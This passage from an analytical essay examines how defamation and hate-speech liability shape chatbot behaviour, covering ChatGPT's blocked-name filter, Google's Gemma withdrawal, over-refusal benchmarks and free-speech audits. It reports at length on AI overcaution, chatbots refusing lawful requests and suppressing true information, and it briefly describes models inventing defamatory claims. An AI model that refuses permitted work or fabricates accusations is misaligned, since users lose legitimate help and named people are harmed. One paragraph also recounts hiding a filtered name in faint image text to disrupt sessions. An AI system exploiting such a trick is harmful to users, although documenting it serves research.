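| Guido Scorza, Italian data protection expert | He explained online how to use the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data about him deleted | Probably a deletion request | Yes |
| Jonathan Zittrain, law professor | None | None | Yes |
| David Faber, television presenter | None | None | Yes |
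| David Mayer, a common name | None that OpenAI has confirmed | None | Yes, until early December |
| Mark Walters, radio host | ChatGPT accused him of embezzlement | Defamation suit in 2023 | No |

Hood's case is the strongest evidence of a legal cause. He gave OpenAI 28 days to act, and the dispute ended in April 2023 when the company agreed to filter out the false statements. By mid-2023, ChatGPT stopped mid-response when it reached his name. Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards says the whole filter began with this settlement and notes that OpenAI has never disputed his account. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* responds that the explanation for the other names is still speculation.

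Techdirt has the stronger argument, at least for Zittrain and Faber. Zittrain has neither threatened to sue nor asked OpenAI to block his name, and he seems not to know why it was on the list. *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2024), a column about Turley's own case, suggests that ChatGPT had told false stories about everyone on the list, but nobody has produced one about Zittrain or Faber. Walters poses the opposite problem for the theory, since he had sued. OpenAI seems to have added names to the filter for several reasons, the most likely being defamation threats and data protection requests.

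OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold certain information about people to protect their privacy, and later that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. Its spokesman Metin Parlak said that the company did not comment on individual cases, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI also declined to say whether Mayer's name had come from a deletion request under European law. The company could reasonably stay silent, because if it explained every entry on the list that did not come from a legal demand, the unexplained entries would reveal who had made one. But its silence also prevents anyone from checking whether the filter is justified.

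The side effects also reached people who were not on the list. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who could not use ChatGPT to sort a class list because one pupil was called David Mayer. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that an attacker could interrupt somebody's session by hiding the name in faint lettering in an image of a maths problem. A website could also stop ChatGPT from reading its pages by including one of the names in its text.

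The filter also applied outside the country where the complaint arose. Hood is Australian and Scorza Italian, but American journalists ran into both blocks. The filter covered OpenAI's own chatbot but not its API, so a deployer running the same model without its own filter could still have given customers a false story about Hood. The Hamm judgment suggests that a German deployer would have been legally responsible for its chatbot's output.

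The block may not always have worked, even inside ChatGPT. A reader commented under Turley's column that a question about "Prof Turley" had produced a full and friendly biography that misspelled his first name as "Jonathon". This is a single anecdote, but one would expect a filter that compares spellings to miss the misspelled name.

The block stayed in place after the news stories. In April 2025, the conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked ChatGPT about Turley and got the same error message, even when it asked whether the chatbot was allowed to talk about him. It is unclear whether the filter still operates. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the main ChatGPT model of that period, from the service in February 2026, but replacing a model does not remove a filter that runs outside it.

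Turley never sued. He had expected a correction, but says OpenAI never contacted him. In his view, ChatGPT first presented him as a harasser and then acted as if he didn't exist, which was harder to complain about. He suggests there might be a "positive right to be known", but notes that no American precedent supports it. A person can therefore sue OpenAI over what ChatGPT writes about them, but would have little basis for suing over its refusal to write anything.

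### A senator's complaint and an activist's settlement

Hood and the consumer association threatened to go to court. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, could also use her position in the Senate to press Google. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in autumn 2025, she questioned a Google representative about news articles invented by Gemma, a family of models that Google releases for developers to download and adapt. The articles linked her and the activist Robby Starbuck to false allegations of child abuse. According to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), she then found that Gemma also produced links to invented articles when asked about her.

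On Friday 31 October 2025, a Republican senator published a letter to Google's chief executive accusing the company's Gemma model of defamation. Hours later, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but was vague about the reason (Whitwam, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*, 2025). Google said it had never meant consumers to ask Gemma factual questions. Developers could still use the model through the API (Android Authority, *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet*, 2025).

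The timing makes it very likely that the letter caused the withdrawal, but it doesn't show that Google acted out of fear of a defamation judgment. Blackburn had not sued, and as a senator she would have had to prove actual malice. She also sat on a committee that oversees technology companies, and she treated the false claims as a political matter. In her office's statement three days later, *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025), she accused Google of a long history of censoring and smearing conservatives. The doctor in the Aachen case, a private person with the same complaint, got a reply that Google would take no action.

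Google's explanation has some merit. A small model without web search is a poor source of facts about people, and somebody who finds it on a public website may not know that. But the withdrawal didn't change the model, which could still invent the same articles for anyone using the API or a downloaded copy. Google can't recall the copies that developers have already downloaded. On 21 November, Blackburn wrote to Google again, complaining that it had not meaningfully answered her.

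Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said he was at the Capitol riot. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised publicly and conceded that the company's first fix, which Starbuck described as a block on his name, had not dealt with the underlying problem. When the two sides settled in August 2025, Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on ideological and political bias in its AI.

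The settlement's remedy, advice on political bias, has little to do with the defamation claim. Whether Starbuck took part in a riot is a question of fact, and a less biased chatbot could still get it wrong by mixing up two people. The advice is more likely to change how the chatbot discusses diversity programmes or immigration, where its answers were never defamatory. Besides the lawsuit, Meta had a political reason to settle. A month earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order against what he called "woke AI" in federal purchasing. So a defamation claim can influence lawful answers on unrelated subjects if the plaintiff has political interests and the company wants to accommodate them.

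### What developers put in their published rules

Companies also write legal risk into the general rules for their models. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists three goals: making useful models, preventing serious harm, and protecting the company's "license to operate" from "legal and reputational harm". OpenAI thus acknowledges that legal exposure shapes its models' behaviour. But it groups legal and reputational harm together, so readers can't use the document to separate their effects.

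OpenAI's Model Spec classifies inaccurate and damaging information about a person as an "execution error", a mistake that a model makes while attempting a legitimate task, such as giving a wrong medication dose. The recommended remedies are to avoid factual errors, express uncertainty and give users what they need to decide for themselves. They do not include a filter on names, but ChatGPT had one that cut off its responses at "Brian Hood". OpenAI notes that the Model Spec is only one part of its approach, alongside usage policies and monitoring, and a reader could not have predicted the filter from the Model Spec alone.

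Other rules concern content that users ask for. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in an earlier version of the spec, which included protecting people's privacy and avoiding hateful content directed at protected groups. That version restricted sensitive personal data but let a model transform such data when the user had supplied it, for example by translating a document. This exception resembles the legal distinction between a provider's own content and other people's, although OpenAI may have made it only because translation reveals nothing new to the user.

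Neither users nor other companies can override the highest-level rules, which include prohibitions on illegal conduct. If two of these rules conflict, the model should "default to inaction", which in practice means declining the request.

When OpenAI adapts to a particular market, it generally doesn't override its more important principles, except to comply with local law. It promises more openness when it significantly changes a model's behaviour because of local laws, especially where human rights are at stake. An error message that gives no reason would fall well short of this promise, which covers OpenAI's own consumer products, including ChatGPT.

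OpenAI has revised the document several times since the name filters became known. In September 2025 it replaced its old style of refusal with "safe completion", which is meant to give users more help and a clearer explanation near a safety limit. An update in August 2026 clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. This helps against defamation because many users ask loaded questions. If somebody asks when the football player was arrested, a model that accepts the premise has to invent a date. The document describes what OpenAI intends, however, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow it.

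Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude should consider the legal, financial and reputational harm that its own behaviour might cause Anthropic, but should otherwise give the company's interests no special weight when informing or advising people. In cases like these, that means Claude should not slant an answer merely because the truth is inconvenient for Anthropic.

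The part of xAI's published prompt that caused trouble in July 2025 encouraged politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Requiring evidence would in principle prevent most defamation, but the prompt left the model to judge how much evidence was enough for a claim about a real person.

### Correcting, hedging, suppressing, withdrawing

The table ranks the changes in these cases by how much true information users get when they ask a question, from most to least.

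| Change | The false statement | True statements on the subject | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting | An accurate one replaces it | They remain | The later Munich overviews |
| Hedging | It may remain, with a warning | They remain but sound less certain | Disclaimers and expressions of uncertainty |
| Suppressing | It disappears | Many disappear with it | The clinic's keyword filter, the names in ChatGPT |
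| Withdrawing | It disappears from that product | Everything else in the product goes too | Gemma in AI Studio, the clinic's chatbot at first |

The person the false statement is about would rank the four options differently. For the football player, hedging is the worst, since even a doubtful accusation can lose him a job, and he would rather the chatbot say nothing about him. Turley might disagree, since a public commentator is worse off when a popular source of information cannot mention him.

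The effect of a change depends on its scale as well as its type. Google's withdrawal of Gemma from one website, a seemingly drastic step, had little effect on people with factual questions because they had many better places to ask them. ChatGPT's filter covered only a handful of names, but it blocked nearly everything the chatbot could say about those people and anyone who shared their names.

It also matters whether users can tell that something is missing. ChatGPT's clumsy error message made the gap obvious, which is how Reddit users found it. The clinic's chatbot gives a smooth, neutral reply, so a patient can't know that the company told it to avoid the subject. As models get better at changing the topic politely, suppression will become harder for outsiders to detect.

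### Why the cheap changes come first

Techdirt argues that blocking names may be the least costly way for an AI company to avoid "nuisance legal threats". Cost is part of the explanation, but the legal process also favours quick fixes. Hood gave OpenAI 28 days, and the consumer association gave the clinic 14. Neither deadline leaves time to retrain a model, so even a company that intends to find a proper solution needs a way to block the statement in the meantime. Once the complaint ends, the company no longer has a deadline for finding that solution.

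A filter also lets a company block a subject without deciding who is right. To correct an answer about a disputed accusation, a provider may have to investigate the accusation as a newspaper would. To correct the Munich overview, Google needed to know whether the publishers had ties to the dubious company, and it told the court that it could not know this.

Correction at scale is harder still. The AI startup Oumi tested Google's overviews for the New York Times and found that 91% of the answers were correct, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of those correct answers, The Decoder reports. Suppose Google deleted every answer that its links failed to support. Out of 100 answers, it would lose

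$$91 \times 0.56 \approx 51$$

correct ones in order to catch some of the nine wrong ones. Google could reduce the loss by finding better sources for the true answers, but that means more searching and slower results for every user. A block on one name, by comparison, affects almost nobody.

None of the companies mentioned the expense of a better fix. OpenAI cited privacy and a faulty tool, Google said that people had used Gemma for the wrong purpose, and the clinic cited a technical mistake. These explanations may be sincere, and the one about privacy fits Scorza's case well. But they only explain why the companies acted, not why they chose the method that removed the most true information.

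A company may choose such a method without legal pressure. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas, and Google responded by removing the label, so the software no longer recognised actual gorillas. A reader commenting on Techdirt's article noted that the label was still missing years later. The threat was to Google's reputation, which suggests that companies choose crude fixes more for engineering reasons than for legal ones.

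Customers push developers to loosen restrictions when they notice what the restrictions take away. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that an update to ChatGPT would reduce "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats, which many people run into every day, and said it was responding to user feedback. Very few people ask about Hood, the Australian mayor, and his name caused ChatGPT to fail for at least a year and a half with little public attention. But OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer", a name that many people share, about a week after Reddit users started joking about it.

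## How much lawful speech chatbots refuse

ChatGPT's name filter affected a handful of people, and journalists could list them. To learn how much lawful speech chatbots withhold overall, researchers have to send them thousands of requests and count the refusals. The count measures over-refusal but doesn't show why a chatbot declined.

One possible explanation is collateral censorship, in which an intermediary suppresses lawful speech because it would bear the liability but gains little from the speech. *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate* describes how governments can exploit this by coercing intermediaries into censoring users instead of coercing the users directly. A chatbot that won't write a limerick about a president is over-refusing whatever the reason, but the refusal is collateral censorship only if the developer feared liability.

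The term "collateral censorship" fits best when a user dictates a post, because the provider is then an intermediary for the user's speech. Several German courts have treated the provider as the speaker when a chatbot answers a question. On that view, a provider that withholds an answer for fear of a lawsuit is censoring itself.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

Researchers often test for needless refusals by pairing harmless requests that look dangerous with dangerous ones, such as "How do I kill a frozen program?" and "How do I kill my neighbour?" A model that reacts to the word "kill" refuses both. XSTest, a set of such prompts from 2023, made the method popular. OR-Bench, from 2024, has a much larger collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

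Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran both tests, and two others about demographic groups, on 21 models with downloadable weights. They calculated two rates for each model:

$$\text{over-refusal} = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmless request})$$

$$\text{harmful compliance} = P(\text{unsafe answer} \mid \text{harmful request})$$

The share of harmless requests that models refused ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%, and it had almost no correlation with the share of harmful requests they complied with ($r = -0.03$). On OR-Bench, the Chinese model Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones.

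Some of the refusals affected the groups that hate speech rules protect. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jews. Its predecessor refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, because a response might seem discriminatory.

Many of these models are small and date from 2023 or 2024. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six recent models scored close to the maximum on the same classic over-refusal tests. But the prompts have been public for years, so developers may have trained on them, and a good score is weaker evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar requests.

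A model can have a low refusal rate because it refuses nothing. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on biology, therefore includes 15 control requests that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time.

Every over-refusal rate depends on who decided which requests were harmless. When a model declines to give reasons why pregnant women should let their partners make decisions for them, Al Hasan and Biswas present this as a safe refusal. The request is sexist, but a chatbot could lawfully answer it in the United States, Germany and France, and a student preparing for a debate might need the answer. A free speech group would probably count the same refusal as a failure.

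Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a scale from one to five. A two is a partial answer or a useful alternative, while a five is a response that scolds the user or rejects even safe related requests. A yes-or-no count would either record both as refusals or record only the five.

### Audits of contested topics

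The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that advocates free expression, tests chatbots on controversial subjects that people may lawfully discuss. Its first audit, *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama 2024), examined six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It found that they refused more than 40% of the prompts and that on some topics they would argue for one side but not the other. When the think tank repeated the tests in 2025, refusals had fallen to about 25%, according to a report from the American free speech group FIRE.

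The Future of Free Speech (2025) then published a broader comparison, in which it gave eight models 64 prompts each. Of these, 24 asked for the arguments behind a position and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one. The subjects included transgender athletes in women's sport, reparations for racism, and the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. The researchers left out anything illegal or likely to create liability. The table shows the share of prompts that each company's model answered.

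| Company | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts, 2025 | All prompts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Meta | 100% | 93% | 95% | not tested |
| Mistral AI | 100% | 93% | 95% | not tested |
| Google | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| OpenAI | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 79% | 80% | 80% | not tested |
| Anthropic | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Alibaba | 75% | 40% | 53% | not tested |

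The American and French models explained every position when asked for arguments and refused only some requests for posts, which a user could publish under their own name. The two Chinese models also refused requests for arguments, always on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of Uyghurs. The Future of Free Speech attributes their weak results to China's strict state control of AI-generated content, which is the clearest sign of law's influence in the audit.

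Small differences in the table mean little. The researchers chose the prompts themselves, wrote them in English and sent each one once. If the 64 prompts were a random sample, Anthropic's 73% would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so the audit can't reliably rank it below OpenAI. Google's rise from 46% to 91% is far too large to be due to chance, although the set of prompts also changed between the two years.

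In a companion study, *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, Greene and Shapiro (2025) generated questions from news headlines and had models argue both sides. No model refused, but some argued the opposite side from the one requested, which is harder for users to notice than a refusal. When asked for a social media post answering "no", the GPT and DeepSeek models wrote one answering "yes" 22% of the time. The opposite error occurred in 11% of cases for GPT and 13% for DeepSeek. Another model, GPT-4o, judged which side each post took, so some of the reversals may be its mistakes.

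A researcher who searched only for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would count all of these posts as compliance. The Future of Free Speech counts an answer that contradicts the request as a refusal, so the two studies' results may differ partly because they define refusal differently.

### Criticism of governments in ten countries

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is a study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In March 2026 the Board's team sent ten models requests about the leaders and institutions of ten countries, collected 13,524 answers and compared them across countries. Five of these countries (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce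 them.

When asked to write critical protest flyers and satirical limericks, the models refused 14% of the time for the permissive countries and 34% for the restrictive ones. The gap appeared only for this kind of request. For both groups, the models declined to give a yes-or-no opinion 41% of the time and refused more than 90% of requests involving violence.

Refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of the requests for critical material about permissive countries and 59% of those about restrictive ones. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 0% and 30%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused about equally often for both groups (23% and 24%), and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests.

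The Oversight Board says it can't determine what caused these refusals. They look like the effect of foreign censorship laws, and Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, but a model's stated reason is poor evidence of what caused its output. The details are also hard to explain as a developer's calculation of legal risk. Turkey had already taken Grok to court over insults to President Erdoğan, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against him that the researchers requested. Both refused all five flyers against the king of Cambodia, which is a much smaller market.

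Local law doesn't explain the refusals about Taiwan either. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 48% of requests for material criticizing Taiwan's authorities, compared with 8% for the other four permissive countries. A more plausible explanation is that models learn from their training texts which subjects are dangerous. For example, articles about critics of the Thai king often mention prison, and articles about Taiwan often mention the risk of war. If this explanation is right, a restrictive law can affect what a chatbot says even if nobody at the company has considered that law.

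The researchers sent all their requests in English from Australia and switched off the cloud services' additional filters. They varied the country in the question but not the user's location, so they couldn't have detected a filter that applies only to users in Germany.

There is less evidence on how the language of a prompt affects refusals. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested whether chatbots could be talked into producing material that a Canadian bill classes as harmful, including incitement to hatred. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash complied in 77% of the English conversations and 47% of the French ones. The model behind ChatGPT did so in 67% and 57%, and Anthropic's Haiku in 0% and 3%. Each model had only about 30 conversations per language, and the tests measured how often models complied with harmful requests, not how often they refused acceptable ones. A French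 prompt also doesn't show which country's law applies, since people write in French in Canada, Belgium and Senegal as well as in France.

### Models as judges of German criminal law

To block only illegal hate speech, a developer would need software that can recognise it. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, von Cossel (2026) had six models classify German social media posts as punishable or not under section 130(1) of the Criminal Code. The main comparison covers 868 posts on which two trained lay annotators agreed.

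Given a plain instruction, the models flagged 89% to 100% of the punishable posts, but only 28% to 37% of the posts they flagged were punishable. They flagged offensive but lawful posts as illegal, an error von Cossel calls "scope drift". Adding the statute and detailed definitions to the prompt did not consistently help.

Results improved when the software split the offence into separate yes-or-no questions and combined the answers by fixed rules. With the three best models, 80% to 86% of the posts flagged this way were punishable. With GPT-5 mini, however, the method found only 14% of the punishable posts. Von Cossel is affiliated with the company behind the method, so an independent test would be more convincing.

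The raw error rate also overstates how much lawful speech such a filter would block. Most of the models flagged posts about Holocaust denial. These flags counted as errors because the question was about subsection 1, and denial falls under subsection 3. A post that denies the Holocaust may still be illegal, although some models flagged posts that merely mentioned the subject.

Other researchers have found different errors. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), which covers the laws of Greece and two other countries, found that models tended not to classify speech as prosecutable. In *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025) gave models different amounts of knowledge about German incitement law and still found a clear gap between the models and legal experts. So whether a filter blocks too much or too little depends heavily on the model and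 its instructions.

Even a perfect classifier could cause over-refusal if a company used it on private chats, where most of section 130 doesn't apply.

### False statements about real people

Defamation is harder to test this way because the wording of an accusation doesn't reveal whether it is true. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) tested how well models classify posts under sections 185 to 187 of the Criminal Code, which cover insult and defamation. Giving the models concrete legal knowledge and a few worked examples improved the results, but the method of choosing the examples made little difference.

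OpenAI has tested how often its models invent facts about people, which the audits of contested speech don't measure. Its test, PersonQA, is a set of factual questions about people. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o1 model answered 47% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 16%, while the newer o3 answered 59% correctly and hallucinated on 33%. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, and so made more true ones and more false ones.

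Both models are now old, and the test counts a wrong birthplace the same as an invented conviction, so the figures don't measure how often chatbots defame people. But they do show that a model that refuses less, and so looks better in an audit of over-refusal, may leave the people it describes worse off.

### Germany's Network Enforcement Act

The closest thing to an experiment on the effects of legal exposure involved social networks. Leuzinger explains that Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 forced them to delete "obviously illegal" posts within 24 hours or face fines of up to €50 million. The act covered incitement to hatred, insult and defamation. Critics expected collateral censorship, because a network that was unsure whether a post was legal could avoid the risk of a fine by deleting it. The DSA has since largely replaced the act.

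*Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (The Future of Free Speech, 2024) examined several thousand comments from Germany, France and Sweden that had been deleted from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels run by media and politicians. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were lawful, depending on the sample. The German figures were the highest, at 99.7% on Facebook and 98.9% on YouTube (Reason, 2024).

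These numbers don't show that the act caused the deletions. Only Germany had the act, yet most deleted comments were lawful in France and Sweden too. The people who run a page can also delete comments, and a newspaper may remove insults or advertising for reasons unrelated to criminal law. Only 25% of the pages and channels published their moderation practices, according to a summary by The Future of Free Speech, so it is often impossible to tell which rule a comment had broken.

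The percentages also answer a different question from an over-refusal rate. Suppose that 100,000 comments include 100 illegal ones, and that moderators delete all of those plus 1% of the lawful ones, which is 999 comments. The lawful share of the deleted comments is then

$$\frac{999}{999 + 100} \approx 91\%,$$

although 99% of lawful comments remain online. The figure that corresponds to over-refusal is the 1%, and a study of deleted comments alone can't reveal it.

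The networks' own figures suggest less caution. Google and Twitter rejected almost four fifths of the complaints they received under the act, and the Counter Extremism Project, which wants stricter removal of terrorist content, concludes that the law didn't change their behaviour significantly. The German government's 2020 evaluation was more positive and credited the act with a clear share of the improvement in how networks handled complaints. *JUSTICE* cites the number of complaints as confirmation, including 811,469 on Twitter in the second half of 2020. But the number of complaints doesn't show whether the networks decided them correctly, and a high rejection rate may only mean that users reported many lawful posts.

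Heldt (2019) argues in *Reading between the lines and the numbers* that the networks' reports are an unsuitable basis for developing the law further. One reason to distrust the reports is that a company could remove a post under its own terms rather than under the act. The Counter Extremism Project notes that companies escaped the risk of severe liability this way. If a network deleted a lawful post out of caution and cited its own terms, the official figures would not show the act's influence.

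The studies therefore do not show whether the act caused large-scale censorship. Their results also apply poorly to chatbots. When a social network deletes a post, the person who wrote it can notice and protest, but a chatbot's refusal leaves no deleted text behind, so excessive caution is easier to hide.

Other differences between chatbots and social networks could make chatbots refuse either more or less lawful speech. A chatbot provider may be liable for an answer as its own content, which gives it more reason for caution than a network has with a stranger's post. But the provider's product is its answers, while a social network loses almost nothing when it deletes one comment among millions. A chatbot can also rewrite a risky sentence and keep the rest of its answer, an option the networks didn't have.

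### How much of this the law explains

Acceptance of controversial prompts rose between February 2024 and autumn 2025 at all three companies that The Future of Free Speech audited in both years. Legal exposure grew over the same period, as Wolf River and Starbuck sued over chatbot answers and regulators began to question X about Grok. If fear of liability caused most refusals, refusals would probably have risen. They might have fallen further without the lawsuits, but some other influence was evidently stronger.

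European law alone also can't explain the differences between companies. All of them offer their models in Europe, yet one company's model refused a quarter of the prompts and xAI's refused none, while Paris prosecutors were investigating xAI's sister company X. Mistral AI is based in France, where hate speech law is strict, but its model answered 95% of the prompts, more than those of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

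Company policy explains more of these refusals than the law does. American law permits most hate speech, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all prohibit users from generating it. Their rules don't resemble a European statute, which suggests they aren't applying European law worldwide. The Future of Free Speech found that only Mistral AI defined precisely which groups its policy protected, while Google's policy told users not to engage in "hatred or hate speech". A company following section 130 of Germany's criminal code would have to consider the group, the type of attack and the public peace. Broad wording is more useful to a company that wants to keep offensive text out of its product, whether or not the text is legal.

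Training can change the refusal rate without any change in the law. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* treats over-refusal as a problem of training incentives, and its method rewards a model for answering harmless prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal patterns stayed fairly stable within a model family across generations and sizes, which they attribute to each company's training objectives.

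Steel and colleagues argue that competition largely corrects excessive caution, because a chatbot that refuses too much loses users to one that doesn't. They present no measurements, and ChatGPT's long-standing block on the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, suggests that competition corrects this caution better for common requests than for rare ones.

Political pressure can lead a company to change its chatbot's answers even without a valid legal threat. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* covers complaints about chatbots that ranked Donald Trump last among presidents. Two First Amendment experts told Platformer that the companies were on solid legal ground. They cited *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a state regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop a gun rights group.

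The law thus seems to explain little of the over-refusal on contested political topics outside China. This evidence doesn't cover false accusations, because the think tank deliberately excluded prompts that could create liability from its audits. Legal risk is greatest when a chatbot discusses a named person's alleged crimes, which is where Hood's threat to sue had a visible effect. An audit could miss this kind of caution even if it were widespread, since few researchers ask chatbots about obscure people.

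Repeated measurements could separate the causes of refusals better than one-off audits. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals over time on more than 400 social issues. Researchers could extend this approach to questions about named people and send them from Germany and the United States. If refusals rose in Germany soon after a ruling like the one in Munich but stayed level in the United States, the law would be the most likely cause.

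## Whether liability pushes developers toward safety

Brian Hood's threat to sue stopped ChatGPT from calling him a criminal, but it also stopped ChatGPT from writing anything else about him. Threats like his improve chatbots if companies usually respond by making answers more accurate, but do harm if companies usually give fewer answers instead.

Some legal scholars hope that liability can do more than protect reputations. They see it as a tool for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend without causing serious harm. The argument has three premises:

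1. Liability makes developers bear the cost of the harm their systems cause.
2. Developers respond by reducing that harm.
3. The means they use, such as more accurate models, monitoring and complaint handling, also make AI safer in general.

### Who pays for a false answer

Economists call harm to outsiders, such as the damage from a false accusation, a negative externality, and their standard remedy is to make whoever causes it pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants courts to make AI companies pay. A government can tax carbon emissions because it can estimate the damage from each ton, but it can't easily estimate how much risk a particular decision at an AI company adds. After harm occurs, though, victims can often trace it to one system and its developer.

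Defamation is one branch of tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe practical advantages of tort law over regulation. Judges can assess a new kind of failure when it comes up, without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and companies find it harder to influence courts in many states than to influence a single regulator. The United States has few alternatives so far. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort liability as the country's "current default governance mechanism" for the most advanced AI.

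In practice, what a company pays bears little relation to the harm it causes. It often pays too little, because many people never learn what a chatbot says about them, and those who sue in the United States face the disclaimers and fault standards that defeated Walters. Benesch sees a clear gap between the damage to people's reputations and their remedies. But a company can also pay too much. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* notes that even weak claims are very expensive to defend against, and that juries may wrongly decide that a safer design was feasible.

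Defenders of liability can reply that it doesn't have to be exact to be useful. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the slowness of American litigation can encourage care, because companies want to avoid years in court. Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, cites research in which bad publicity from lawsuits deterred companies more than the money they had to pay. The first premise is therefore roughly right if it means only that liability makes causing harm worse for the company.

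### Better answers or fewer answers

The second premise has some support from other industries. Courts have long let people sue over badly designed products, and car makers kept making cars despite such lawsuits. The theory, as The Volokh Conspiracy explains it, is that inventors who have to pay for injuries will look for designs that are both new and safe.

Unlike a car maker, a chatbot company can withdraw a small part of its product at almost no cost. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, gives the example of a user who asks about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever somebody used the answer to harm themselves, it would have good reason to make the model "clam up" far more often than is desirable. He notes that Anthropic is aware of the problem, since its constitution for Claude warns against "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability".

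Volokh expects the same for defamation. He predicts that companies will limit what their chatbots say, at least about real people, and that users will then find it harder to learn accurate information about anyone. A reporter can take extra care over a story about a private person and worry less about one on a senator. Volokh doubted in 2023 that software could reliably distinguish private people from public figures, so caution meant for private people might also soften answers about politicians. Current models can easily recognise a senator, but people like Keene and Walters, who are public figures only on certain subjects, are still hard for both models and judges to classify.

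The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI?* argues that the threat of lawsuits may silence AI developers more than it silenced newspapers, because a newspaper can review every sentence before printing it, while a chatbot produces too much text for its developer to do the same. A developer can use software to review the text, but the outcome then depends on the software's quality and price.

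Weil replies that if developers can make their systems much safer without making them much less useful, the threat of liability will mostly push them to do so. That is plausible, since a refusal earns the company nothing and annoys its customers. But the second premise then depends on how much less useful a good safeguard makes the system.

### Whether careful answers make AI safer in general

The third premise is the least certain. In its favour, a company that records what its chatbot writes, tests it regularly and has staff who can act on a complaint within days will also notice sooner if the chatbot starts giving dangerous medical advice. Ramakrishnan adds that if courts ask whether a company took reasonable care, its chief lawyer can tell the executives that good testing may protect them from ruin. Lawyers and compliance staff then have more influence on decisions that businesspeople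 and programmers might otherwise make alone.

A filter that blocks certain people's names does nothing for safety in general. Even accuracy improves safety only to a limited extent, because a model with perfect knowledge of people's criminal records could still help somebody write malicious software. It could also pursue a goal its developer never intended, which fact-checking its sentences wouldn't reveal.

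The premise therefore holds better for organisations than for techniques. A team that investigates false accusations can learn to investigate other failures, but software that compares claims with web pages remains limited to that task. If a company handles legal risk entirely through its lawyers and a list of blocked names, its engineers learn nothing from the complaints.

### A model of silence, care and carelessness

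A calculation with invented numbers shows when the second premise holds. Suppose that an answer about a person is worth 1.00 to society as a whole, and that the developer receives 0.10 of this through subscriptions or advertising. The chance that the answer contains a damaging falsehood is 0.2%, and such a falsehood does harm worth 100. One falsehood in a hundred leads to a lawsuit, which costs the developer 20,000 on average, including lawyers' fees. The value of answering is then

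$$\text{society: } 1.00 - 0.002 \times 100 = +0.80$$

$$\text{developer: } 0.10 - 0.002 \times 0.01 \times 20{,}000 = -0.30$$

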